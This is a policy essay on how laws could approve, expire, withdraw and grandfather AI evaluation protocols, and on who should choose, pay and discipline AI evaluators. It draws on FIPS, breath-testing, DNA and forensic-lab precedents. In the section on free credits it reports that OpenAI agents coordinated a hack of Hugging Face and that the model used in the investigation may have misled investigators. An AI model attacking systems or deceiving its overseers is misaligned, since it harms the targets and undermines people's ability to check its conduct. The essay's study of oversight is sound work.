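Withdrawing a protocol has to be quicker than retiring it, and FIPS 140 has separate labels for the two. In NIST's *Validated Modules*, "historical" means that a certificate is more than five years old or that the programme's requirements have changed, and agencies should not put the module in new systems. "Revoked" means that the validation is no longer valid and nobody may cite it to show compliance. AI protocols need the same two labels, with months of notice before retirement and withdrawal taking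 effect on the day the authority publishes it.

San Joaquin and colleagues work through an example in which a safety institute withdraws a university group's benchmark. The benchmark tests whether AI models help users make controlled chemicals, and because the matter is urgent, the institute tells the group only afterwards. The group appeals and produces a better version that covers more compounds, and the institute directs users to it. A legal version of this procedure would need to limit the emergency power, for example by having the withdrawal lapse after 90 days unless an independent panel confirmed it.

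The law must also state what applies while no protocol is on the list, or developers could face the situation that Hurst describes. A developer that wants to show that a model is safe could defend another method before the regulator, case by case. Where a high score would bring duties, the developer of a new model could take on the lighter ones, such as reporting, until a replacement protocol is listed. The authority could shorten the gap by keeping a reserve protocol with secret items that no developer has run.

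### Expiry dates or review on evidence

A protocol could expire on a fixed date, or stay on the list until evidence showed that it no longer worked. The second option seems more rational because it keeps good tests in use, but it depends on someone starting the review and finishing it. NIST reviewed FIPS 140-2 on schedule, then kept it for more than a decade because the parties could not agree on a replacement. In 2017, the federal specifications for breath testers still dated from 1993.

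If a protocol has a fixed expiry date, it lapses unless someone acts, so the people who want to keep it have to produce the evidence. NIST sets such dates for individual cryptographic modules. For example, the Go Cryptographic Module's certificate in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) has a sunset date of November 12, 2031. The drawbacks are a rush before every deadline and the loss of a sound test if the authority is short of staff when a deadline falls.

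Five years would be far too long for AI. Suppose that a protocol is equally likely to fail in any month and that protocols last 18 months on average, about as long as SWE-bench Verified did. The chance that a protocol has failed after t months is then 1 − e^(−t/18), which is 28% after six months, 49% after 12 and 96% after five years. A 12-month term seems about right, renewable if the reference panel and a check for leaks find no problems. The early triggers above would cover anything that goes wrong before the term ends. Expired protocols should also have a short grace period, perhaps 60 days, so that a late signature doesn't leave the law without a test.

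Reviewers renewing a protocol need to consider evidence from outside it. Kalkar and colleagues note that a method can stop being valid even when the system under test hasn't changed, because new evidence may reveal behaviour that the method missed. Project Naptime gave an old model better tools and revealed behaviour that CyberSecEval 2 had missed.

### The calendar problem

Rules take years and AI tests have lasted months.

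| What | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-2 to approval of FIPS 140-3 | 2001 to March 2019 | About 18 years |
| EPA updates of water methods, proposal to final rule | Rules of 2017, 2021 and 2024 | 30, 19 and 14 months |
| Validation of OpenSSL's new encryption methods | April 2025 to November 2026 | 19 months |
| SWE-bench Verified, release to withdrawal | August 2024 to February 2026 | 18 months |
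| FrontierMath Tier 4, launch to saturation | July 2025 to September 2026 | 14 months |
| SWE-bench Pro as OpenAI's recommended test | February to July 2026 | 5 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected version to saturation | June to September 2026 | 3 months |

If an agency had proposed SWE-bench Verified as a legal standard on the day of its release and moved as fast as the EPA's quickest update, the rule would have been in force for about four months before OpenAI abandoned the test. At the pace of the 2021 update, the final rule would have come out a month after OpenAI abandoned it. Kalkar and colleagues put the average time between a leading laboratory's model releases at about two months, so the agency would have missed at least seven models while it waited.

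The problem is somewhat smaller than these lifetimes suggest. Two of the four AI tests in the table ended because they could no longer rank the best models, but a regulator could have kept using them as a threshold. Flawed tasks and leaked answers, however, would have damaged a legal test as badly as a research one.

The FIPS lists suggest a two-step process. A legislature or agency would go through full rulemaking once, to fix the legal use, the level of harm that matters, the validation evidence a protocol needs and the body that decides. That body would then choose versions by public notice. It might spend two months running a candidate on the reference models, two months taking comments, a month deciding and a month giving notice. A 60-day comment period was enough for NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations, though that draft was voluntary and nobody stood to lose money by it. Developers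 with a legal duty to comply would probably ask for longer, and a court might agree with them if the body had changed the pass mark and called it a technical update. The full rulemaking should therefore set the pass mark, or at least the range within which the body may set it.

Six months is still longer than SWE-bench Pro lasted as a recommendation, so the authority can't wait for one protocol to fail before starting on the next. The number of successors it needs in preparation at any time is the time to build and approve one divided by the time each lasts. If building a range takes a year and approval takes six months, and each version lasts 18 months, it needs one. If each lasts six months, it needs three, along with a permanent staff who can write hard tasks and don't work for the companies being evaluated.

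## What happens to models and results approved under an old version

If an authority replaces its protocols every year or so, many models on sale will have passed a version no longer accepted for new tests. The law has to specify whether those passes remain valid. Keeping them valid is called grandfathering, and it can apply to a past result, a model still in use, or an evaluator's status.

### A result, a model and an evaluator

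A past result records what an evaluator found on a particular day, but a model in use continues to pose whatever risk the test was meant to detect. An evaluator's status applies to its future work. The table shows what each choice would mean.

| | Keep it | Keep it for a time | Require a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past result | Decisions based on it stand, and it can support new ones | It can support new decisions until a set date | An evaluator reruns the model, if the developer still has it |
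| Model in use | It stays on sale under its old approval | It stays on sale until a deadline | It must pass the new version to stay on sale |
| Evaluator's status | The evaluator can sign results under the new version at once | It can do so for some months while it qualifies | It signs nothing under the new version until it passes a proficiency test |

The case for keeping old approvals is strongest for past results, at least for decisions already made. If a developer filed a report in 2027 because its model scored above a threshold, a different score in 2028 doesn't make the report a mistake. The case is weakest for evaluators, because retesting them with planted skills would take only 20 working days and a failure affects only their future work.

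Models already in use are harder to deal with. If 40 approved models are on sale when a new hacking protocol takes effect, retesting them all at 85 runs each and Zero Energy's median price of $168 a run would cost about $571,000, which their developers could easily afford. But if each test also needs 20 working days of elicitation by a team, ten teams would take 80 working days, or about four months, to test all 40. A rule that demanded new passes at once would force models off the market while they waited to be retested, so any grace period should be at least long enough to retest them all.

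### Breath devices and DNA profiles that kept their approval

The US road-safety agency NHTSA faced this problem in 1993, when it revised its specifications for evidential breath devices. It had tested devices at blood-alcohol levels of 0.050, 0.101 and 0.151, as well as at zero. States were lowering their limits, especially for young drivers, and the Department of Transportation planned to act on workers' readings of 0.02 and 0.04. NHTSA's *Highway Safety Programs; Model Specifications for Devices to Measure Breath Alcohol* (1993) changed the test levels to 0.020, 0.040, 0.080 and 0.160 and added a check that acetone on the breath did not distort the reading.

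Devices that had met only the 1984 specifications stayed on the list with an asterisk. They were no less accurate than before, but NHTSA had no evidence of how they performed at the new low levels. The agency could still call in listed devices for retesting, but only against the part of the specification that had changed. NHTSA's 2017 list still had at least 40 entries with asterisks.

The Department of Transportation's *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (1994) rejected those devices for the department's own programme, which needed accurate readings at 0.02. The old approval therefore counted only for uses whose requirements the old test had covered. An AI authority could likewise let a model that passed at a budget of 10 million tokens keep its approval for uses where that budget is realistic, and withdraw it where the law assumes an attacker with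 a larger budget.

The department took 11 months after the new specifications came out to amend its definition of an acceptable device so that it cited them by date. An approval that remains valid for only some uses should state those uses explicitly, because an asterisk is easy to overlook.

The FBI kept old records in a different way. DNA laboratories compare people at chosen places on the genome, called loci or markers. According to the FBI's *Combined DNA Index System (CODIS)*, the number of markers required for the national database rose from 13 to 20 on January 1, 2017, after nearly seven years of preparation. One reason was to tell people apart more reliably as the database grew. Suppose a partial profile from a crime scene would match one unrelated person in 10 million. A search of one million profiles would produce 0.1 false matches on average, and a search of 10 million would produce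 one, even with the same markers.

The new set contains all 13 old markers. The FBI kept them so that new profiles would match those already stored, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *Applying Internal Validation Guidelines for Expanded STR Loci Kits* (2017). SAKI TTA's *Switching to 20 Core CODIS Loci and the Impact on SAKI Testing*, a federally funded brief for laboratories, reports that most stored profiles had only the old 13 and that searches still used those markers. When an old profile matches a new one, analysts calculate the strength of the match from the markers the two share. A laboratory needed permission to upload 13-marker profiles after its deadline.

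An AI protocol could likewise keep a core of old tasks in each new version, so that evaluators could compare old and new results on those tasks. This would work less well than it does for DNA, because developers could train models on the core tasks. Those tasks would have to stay secret and would eventually need replacing too.

### Old results that courts and the FBI reopened

Some old results didn't deserve to survive. The table gives four American examples.

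| What authorities reopened | Scale | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey breath tests | 20,667 breath samples | An official allegedly skipped a required calibration check |
| Massachusetts breath tests, 2011–2019 | About 27,000 defendants | The state's testing office had poor calibration procedures and withheld records of failed calibrations |
| FBI hair comparisons, before 2000 | Errors in 257 of the first 268 trials reviewed | Examiners told juries more than the comparison could support |
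| FBI bullet-lead analysis | About 2,500 cases, with testimony in fewer than a fifth | The chemistry couldn't tie a bullet to a particular box |

The approved method in New Jersey was sound. The state's courts had accepted the Alcotest in *Chun*, and the model the state uses appears on the federal list without an asterisk. Every six months an official had to heat a test solution to 34 degrees Celsius, the temperature of human breath, and confirm the temperature with a thermometer traceable to NIST standards. Prosecutors charged Marc Dennis, who did this work in five counties, with skipping the thermometer and certifying that he had used it. Eileen Cassidy had pleaded guilty to drunk driving solely because of a reading from one of the machines he checked.

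The state argued that two other temperature probes made the thermometer redundant, and that no other state using the Alcotest required one. The judge who heard the evidence disagreed, and the New Jersey Supreme Court adopted his findings in *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018). The manufacturer had made and calibrated both probes, so the thermometer was the only independent check. The protocol also required officials to abandon a calibration if the thermometer gave the wrong reading, which would make no sense if the thermometer were redundant. The state claimed that ten things would have to fail together for a bad calibration to go unnoticed, but the judge found that three fairly minor errors would be enough. One expert said that an error of one degree could shift a reading by 7%, according to Courthouse News. With a shift that large, a driver whose true level was 0.075 could get a reading of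 0.080, the legal limit.

The court ruled the results inadmissible without finding that any particular reading was wrong. It ordered the state to notify everyone affected and let people with closed cases seek relief. Because the state had taken about a year to tell defendants, the court also relaxed the usual five-year time limit. More than 13,000 of the cases had ended in findings of guilt, and in January 2019 the New Jersey Supreme Court (2019) gave one retired judge statewide authority over them.

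Massachusetts defendants jointly challenged the state's breath tests and discovered during the litigation that the Office of Alcohol Testing had withheld hundreds of records of failed calibrations. In *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), the state's highest court excluded results from devices that the office had certified between June 2011 and April 2019. It also let people who had pleaded guilty or been convicted on that evidence challenge the outcome without proving the office's misconduct again.

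The FBI's reviews dealt with what its experts had claimed. Examiners had often implied that a microscope could show that two similar hairs came from one person, but it can show only that two hairs differ, not that they share a source. The FBI and the Justice Department reviewed old trials with two defence organisations and announced their first results in 2015. Courts had sentenced 33 of the defendants in the flawed cases to death, and nine of them had been executed. In bullet-lead analysis, the laboratory measured the trace metals in a bullet accurately, but the National Research Council reported in 2004 that nobody could say how many other bullets shared the same mixture. The FBI gave up the technique the next year.

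### Superseded or wrong

A test is superseded when a better one replaces it but its old results still support the claims people made from them. It was wrong if those results never supported the claims. The 13 DNA markers were superseded, while bullet-lead analysis was wrong. Dennis's calibration method was right, but his calibrations were wrong if he skipped the check.

Numbers make the difference clearer. Take again the case where wrongly doing nothing is 99 times as harmful as wrongly acting, so an authority should act when the probability of danger exceeds 1%. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and version 1 of a protocol clears 5% of dangerous models and 95% of harmless ones. The chance that a model it has cleared is dangerous is:

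(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.6%

If version 2 clears only 2% of dangerous models, that is a good reason to use it from now on, but a model that passed version 1 still has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, which is below the threshold. If researchers instead discover that version 1 had been clearing 50% of dangerous models, that chance rises to about 5.5% for every model it cleared, and the old passes no longer justify leaving those models alone.

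Withdrawing a model that people rely on does more harm than delaying a new one. If it did three times as much harm, the threshold for withdrawal would rise from 1% to about 3%. That is a fair reason to treat existing models more leniently when a test is superseded, but at 5.5% they would still be withdrawn.

A single result can be sound for one claim and wrong for another, as with Zero Energy and its misconfigured router. A bridging study shows only that two versions disagree, so someone still has to find out why. If version 2 flags more models because it uses a larger budget to represent a richer attacker, it is testing a different claim. If a better harness reveals abilities that version 1 was supposed to detect, as Project Naptime did with CyberSecEval 2, version 1 was wrong.

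### Systems already on the EU market

The EU's AI Act uses several of these rules at once. It temporarily grandfathers general-purpose models put on the market before August 2, 2025, when the duties for such models began, by giving their providers until August 2, 2027 to comply.

The rule for high-risk systems is more generous. If a system is already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, the Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. For listed uses such as hiring software, an amending law has moved that start date to December 2, 2027. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the provider meeting the high-risk requirements, while a rival tool released in January 2028 would have to meet them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if unchanged, and parts of the EU's large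 border and policing databases must comply by the end of that year.

The rule for high-risk systems gives providers a reason not to improve old products. A provider that found a way to make its hiring tool fairer might lose its exemption by making the change. Small repairs should not end the exemption, because the Act's preamble equates a significant change with the "substantial modification" that triggers a new assessment elsewhere in the law. But a provider unsure whether a change is significant may prefer not to make it.

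NHTSA's 1993 notice handled changes to devices better by requiring the manufacturer of a listed device to submit a planned change before making it. The agency then decided whether to retest. The agency asked what the change was for, whether existing devices would also get it, whether it could affect any property in the specification, and how the manufacturer would document it for users. A developer could answer the same questions about a model update in a page or two.

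The Commission treats everything a provider builds from one large pre-training run as the same general-purpose model, before and after release. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows how a developer might write a policy under the EU's code of practice, quotes the Commission's guidance. Under this guidance, the duty to manage risk lasts as long as the model is being developed. But a model released in July 2025 presumably also keeps its extra two years to comply, however much its provider has trained it since.

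It would be a poor rule for test results, as the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview showed on Cooling Tower. Kalkar and colleagues take the opposite approach. They say a finding covers one version of a system in one setting, and an evaluator has to reassess it whenever an updated version goes into use or the surrounding software changes. That is safer, but developers update models so often that fully retesting every update would occupy the evaluators needed for new models.

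### Models similar to one already assessed

The code of practice reduces the requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A developer normally repeats its full risk assessment of its most capable models at least every six months and gives outside evaluators access to them. In METR's example, a model that qualifies is exempt from both requirements. Lighter checks continue, scheduled in the example at each doubling of effective computing power, after each round of further training, and before the model gets new tools.

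To earn the label, a model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, and have no known differences that could foreseeably increase the risk. The reference model must have gone through the full process or been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

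Requiring an assessed reference stops a developer from comparing each update only with the last. Otherwise, ten updates that each gained three points would add up to 30 points with no full assessment. But the exception for models from before July 2025 lets a developer use a reference that no outsider has tested, which indirectly extends grandfathering to newer models.

Lightweight benchmarks also detect small changes poorly. On a set of 200 questions that a model gets about half right, chance alone can move the gap between two models by up to ten points, so a real gain of five points could easily go unnoticed. A benchmark with no elicitation can also miss an ability that appears only with better tools. The comparison seems adequate for a minor update to a model well below the threshold, but an authority should want the full evaluation for a model close to it.

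### One model under each rule

Suppose a law lets a developer release a model only if it succeeds in fewer than 20% of its runs on an approved hacking protocol. A model passes version 1 of the protocol on November 15, 2027 and goes on sale that day. Version 2 becomes mandatory on January 10, 2028, and the developer releases an update to the model on March 6. The last column shows the number of days, up to May 2, on which the model on sale had passed only version 1.

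| Rule | On January 10 | On March 6 | Days resting on version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the approval, as NHTSA does for listed devices | Nothing changes | The authority decides whether the update needs a test | 169 if it doesn't, 112 if it does |
| Keep it until a significant change, as for EU high-risk systems | Nothing changes | The update must pass version 2 only if the change is significant | 169 or 112 |
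| Keep it for six months | Nothing changes until July 10 | The update shares the old approval until July 10 | 169 |
| Compare with the assessed model, as in the EU code | Nothing changes | No full test if the update is similarly safe or safer | 169 |
| One result for each model version, as Kalkar and colleagues propose | Nothing changes | The update must pass version 2 | 112 |
| New test at once | The model must pass version 2 or leave the market | The update must pass version 2 | 56 |

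Most of these rules are tolerable if version 2 is merely better than version 1. The six-month rule has a loophole, since a developer could release a much more capable update in March and sell it until July based on a test that a weaker model passed. Ending the approval at the deadline or at the first significant update, whichever came first, would easily close it.

Suppose that on May 2 the authority discovers that version 1's scoring code had recorded some successful attacks as failures. Where the updated model now on sale has already passed version 2, it is unaffected. Everywhere else, its approval no longer has a basis. Under the EU code, a reference model can lose its status, and the developer then has six months to find another or put the newer model through the full process. Here the deadline would be November 2, almost a year after the faulty pass. Six months is too long when the test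 was wrong, though it is reasonable when a test has only been superseded.

The authority should first rescore the logs. If it kept them, it could recalculate every version 1 result within days without running any models. Suppose the November model's corrected score is 30%. Its approval should end immediately, and the developer should restrict access or tighten the model's cyber safeguards until the current version of the model passes version 2. If the corrected score is 12%, the old pass can stand. Rescoring wouldn't help if the flaw had been too small a token budget. New Jersey couldn't rescore anything either, because nobody had taken the thermometer readings. The court recommended that officials record them in future.

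An authority shouldn't fine the developer for selling the model between November and May if it followed version 1 honestly. If the flaw had instead recorded failed attacks as successes, a developer that paid a penalty or delayed a release because of its score should be able to have the decision reopened and any penalty refunded.

If the November model attacked someone's company in February, the developer might have defended itself in court by pointing to the pass, and the case might have ended before anyone found the flaw. The authority should therefore publish a list of every result the flaw affects, with the model version and the evaluator's name, and tell the people who relied on those results. Any time limit for reopening a case should run from that notice, so that people don't lose time because the authority was slow to warn them.

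## Who should choose, pay and discipline the evaluator

An authority can catch honest mistakes by rechecking old results against a better protocol. But an evaluator who wants to keep a client can make a result look better without lying, by putting less effort into elicitation or describing a bad finding gently. Approving the protocol or the evaluator does little to prevent this if the tested company still chooses and pays the evaluator.

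Most laws leave that arrangement in place. Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028, though they will still choose their auditors. The law bars them from hiring an auditor with whom they share a financial interest but creates no licence, register or disciplinary board, according to an article in The Korea Times. Its authors run an AI assurance company, so they would gain from a larger profession.

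Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reported. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has heard evaluators say they must be careful because they want the companies to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

### Free credits and social ties

METR is more careful than most evaluators about where its money comes from. It relies on donations, including from foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute, and earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses funding from AI companies and gifts from their employees, but it does accept large amounts of free model credits from developers. METR (2026) disclosed that a thief had used about $600,000 worth of credits that one developer had donated.

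OpenAI also gave METR free credits for its best-known investigation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, then spent six days in OpenAI's offices. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of about 1,200 agents, which took roughly $400,000 in credits, according to The Next Web. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

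The investigators disclosed these limits. Their opening statement, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), adds that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they said so. Credits don't pay salaries, so they probably create less pressure than a fee would. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. An evaluator who needs donated credits to work would struggle to meet that test.

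Friendships can also affect an evaluator's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside. Disclosure lets readers take such ties into account, but they still can't know how much to allow for them.

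### What employee-like access has meant so far

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading developers give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to doing this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

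Anthropic's arrangement with METR began on October 15, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of OpenAI's terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes Anthropic's three tiers of evaluator.

| Company and evaluator | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR (top tier) | Six people with company laptops, offices and tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk team | No approval needed; narrow redactions, which METR may describe and dispute |
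| Anthropic: SecureBio (bottom tier) | Narrow reviews | Needs Anthropic's permission |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models covertly work against their developers | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential details, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in one very large training run; a second study awaits agreement | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential details |
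| OpenAI: Transluce | Six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, with a longer study planned for 2027 | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams. As thezvi points out,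 none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the first job on Amodei's list.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which helps readers see where evidence is missing. A regulator could rely on these reports for the questions they cover, but they are weak evidence about everything else because OpenAI helped choose the questions.

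### The October dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns and said there was a further breach of trust that the researchers had not mentioned.

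The researchers believe OpenAI fired them for safety advocacy and that its stated reasons were a pretext. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He wrote that the company cited his communications with METR, which were part of his job, but gave no details. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*.

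Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the three employees shared. Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to say less to evaluators, who need staff to tell them where to look. A statute could help by listing what an employee may tell a designated evaluator. California's expert panel suggested a related step, extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

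### The credit rating agencies

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy researcher Keller Scholl argues that a market of approved evaluators would repeat a failure from finance. Before 2008, banks bundled loans into securities and paid government-certified credit rating agencies to grade them. If an analyst refused to give a bundle the top grade, AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. Strict agencies lost business immediately, while lax ones were penalized only years later and never severely enough to threaten their survival.

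Scholl thinks customers won't correct the problem in AI. Building buyers want strict fire codes because they don't want to lose the building, but some AI buyers may prefer a lenient verifier because a disaster would mostly harm others. He is also sceptical of fines, noting that the accountants for the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid just $745,000.

Supporters of a licensed market, such as Hadfield and Clark, can reply that the government would judge private regulators by outcomes and could take away their licences, which would give them an incentive to perform well. Nobody judged the rating agencies by measured outcomes, and a 2006 law barred the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from regulating the substance of their ratings.

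How much it has to lose depends on how many clients it has. Suppose that it has n clients, each worth V in future profit, and that the authority has a chance q of catching a false pass and revoking the licence. Signing the false pass keeps one client, worth V, but puts q × n × V at risk. Honesty therefore pays when:

n × q > 1

An evaluator with 50 clients has a reason to be honest if the authority catches more than 2% of false passes. If its only clients are the six companies that signed the White House document, the authority must catch more than 17%. The licensed market therefore looks more promising for ordinary business software than for the most advanced models, where clients are few and errors are hard to detect.

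The obvious fix is to assign evaluators at random. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to make evaluators improve their methods. He offers no full alternative, but insists that such a market makes no sense if safety is the main goal. Under random assignment, evaluators could still compete for the good opinion of whoever assigns the work.

### Other ways to choose and pay

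The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who checks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed market | The developer | The developer | The government, by outcomes |
| Pooled fund | An independent committee | Developers, through compulsory fees | A separate oversight body |
| Assignment by the state | State officials | Probably the developer | The state, through licences |
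| Accounting model | The company | The company | A specialist inspector |
| Government testing | The government | Taxpayers | Legislatures and courts |

Kalkar and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for a pooled fund. A law would make companies pay in advance, on a sliding scale. A fund administrator, governed separately from the body that designates evaluators, would choose one for each job. Evaluators would bid by submitting a test plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids that met the technical and security requirements. A company could object to an evaluator's documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement. Evaluators would be paid for finishing stages of work, and would earn nothing extra for a pass or for finding more faults. Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooled payment.

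There is good evidence for this approach from outside AI. In Gujarat, India, factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories went on to cut pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the repeat measurements may explain much of the improvement. An AI authority would find it harder to make such checks, because rerunning an evaluation takes far more work than sampling a chimney.

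Politics may be a bigger obstacle than design. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities. The final law ordered a study instead, and the SEC never set the board up.

California's panel recommended that the state license verifiers and consider having officials assign them to companies. One of the panel's four members was Hadfield, an originator of the licensed market, in which developers choose their evaluator. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has a similar power to order an independent review of a financial firm, appoint the reviewer itself and make the firm pay. If AI developers still paid assigned evaluators directly, they could put pressure on them by disputing invoices or refusing extra hours.

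In accounting, companies hire their own auditors, and oversight concentrates on inspecting the audits. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the largest audit firms every year and others at least every three years. The law that created the board also bars auditors from selling many consulting services to their audit clients, and Kalkar and colleagues want a similar ban for AI evaluators. In 2023, the board's inspectors judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46% of the audits they reviewed, though they had picked many of those audits because they looked risky. A client can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one, so inspection addresses only part of Scholl's complaint.

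### Testing by governments

A government laboratory has no client to lose by reporting bad results. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which Google supported, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has also shown skill. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time.

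Both bodies need developers' consent to access unreleased models, so they face the same soft pressure as METR. Governments can also change the bodies' priorities, as the US did in 2025 when it refocused CAISI on national security. Governments also want things from AI companies, and Britain, for example, has signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their models in public services.

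The European AI Office has the strongest legal position, because it can demand access. A scientific panel, which has had 60 members since June 2026, can prompt its investigations. But the office pays METR for technical help, so even a public tester with legal powers draws on the same small pool of people.

That pool is the tightest constraint. If each of the six White House signatories had three assessments a year on the scale of Apollo's, each taking six people four months, the work would require 36 full-time evaluators. METR's website lists only about 25 technical staff. Money is less of a problem. At $300,000 a year per person and $400,000 of credits per assessment, the total would be $18 million, or $3 million per company. That is 0.6% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the level at which SB 53's heavier duties begin.

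Kalkar and colleagues would use part of the pooled fund to train new evaluators. They worry that today's evaluators and developers share friends and ideas about risk. Assigning evaluators at random from a like-minded group would not reduce that bias.

### Crime laboratories and the police

Forensic laboratories worked for clients with a stake in the results long before AI evaluators did, although the client was usually the state. The National Research Council's 2009 report on forensic science recommended removing public crime laboratories from the control of police and prosecutors. It also recommended a new federal institute to oversee the field, which Congress never created.

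Experts can favour the side they work for without anyone asking them to. In an experiment published in 2013, Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files. They randomly told some that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, and the gap was larger on the measure that left more to judgement. Elicitation also leaves much to judgement, so an evaluator who feels part of a developer's team may stop looking for capabilities a little early.

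Houston followed the council's advice. In 2014, after scandals in its police laboratory, the city handed the work to an independent body, the Houston Forensic Science Center, which later ran the blind tests of its own staff.

Separation from the police isn't enough, as scandals at two Massachusetts drug laboratories showed. The state's health department, not the police, ran both laboratories for most of the time the misconduct went on. Annie Dookhan, a chemist at the Hinton laboratory in Boston, certified samples as drugs without testing them. Her output was several times that of her colleagues, which should have been a warning. Managers learned in June 2011 that she had broken the rules for handling evidence, but the state didn't close the laboratory until August 2012. At the Amherst laboratory, Sonja Farak used drugs that she was supposed to test or keep as reference samples.

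The courts took years to deal with the results. In 2017 the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 cases that relied on Dookhan's work, after prosecutors chose to keep only a few hundred. In 2018 it ordered the dismissal of cases that relied on Farak's work. The order also covered samples that other chemists at Amherst tested during her last four years there. About 16,000 cases were dismissed because of the Farak scandal. Many of the defendants in both scandals had already served their sentences.

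### Suspension, revocation and rechecking

A licence law should state in advance which faults lead to which penalties. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body review a mix of random, high-stakes and disputed evaluations. An evaluator would get a deadline to correct minor problems and would have to redo unsupported work at its own expense. Serious or repeated faults would stop it from getting new assignments and could end its designation. The table expands on that scheme and adds rules for old results.

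| What the reviewer finds | What happens to the evaluator | What happens to its past results |
|---|---|---|
| A reporting error | A deadline to correct it | It reissues the report |
| A conclusion that the evidence doesn't support | It repeats the work at its own cost | The authority flags that result |
| A failed proficiency test | No new work of that kind until it passes | Another evaluator rechecks a sample |
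| An undisclosed conflict of interest | Suspension while the authority investigates | Another evaluator rechecks every result for that developer |
| Invented or concealed results | Immediate suspension, then revocation after a hearing | Another evaluator rechecks everything it signed |

Suspension has to be fast, because a suspect evaluator may be signing new results every week. The authority should be able to suspend an evaluator the same day, publish the reason, and hold a hearing within perhaps 30 days. Revocation can wait for the hearing. The evaluator should be able to appeal to someone who had no part in the decision, since a false accusation could destroy a small firm.

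Rerunning a sample of an evaluator's results is adequate for catching honest incompetence but a poor way to find fraud. Suppose an evaluator signed 40 results and invented four of them. Another evaluator who reran ten chosen at random would have about a 30% chance of missing all four. Once fraud is proven, the authority should therefore recheck all 40 results and treat each as unreliable until it has been rechecked. Massachusetts courts reached a similar position in 2014 on Annie Dookhan, a state drug-lab chemist, when they stopped requiring defendants to prove that she had mishandled their particular drug samples.

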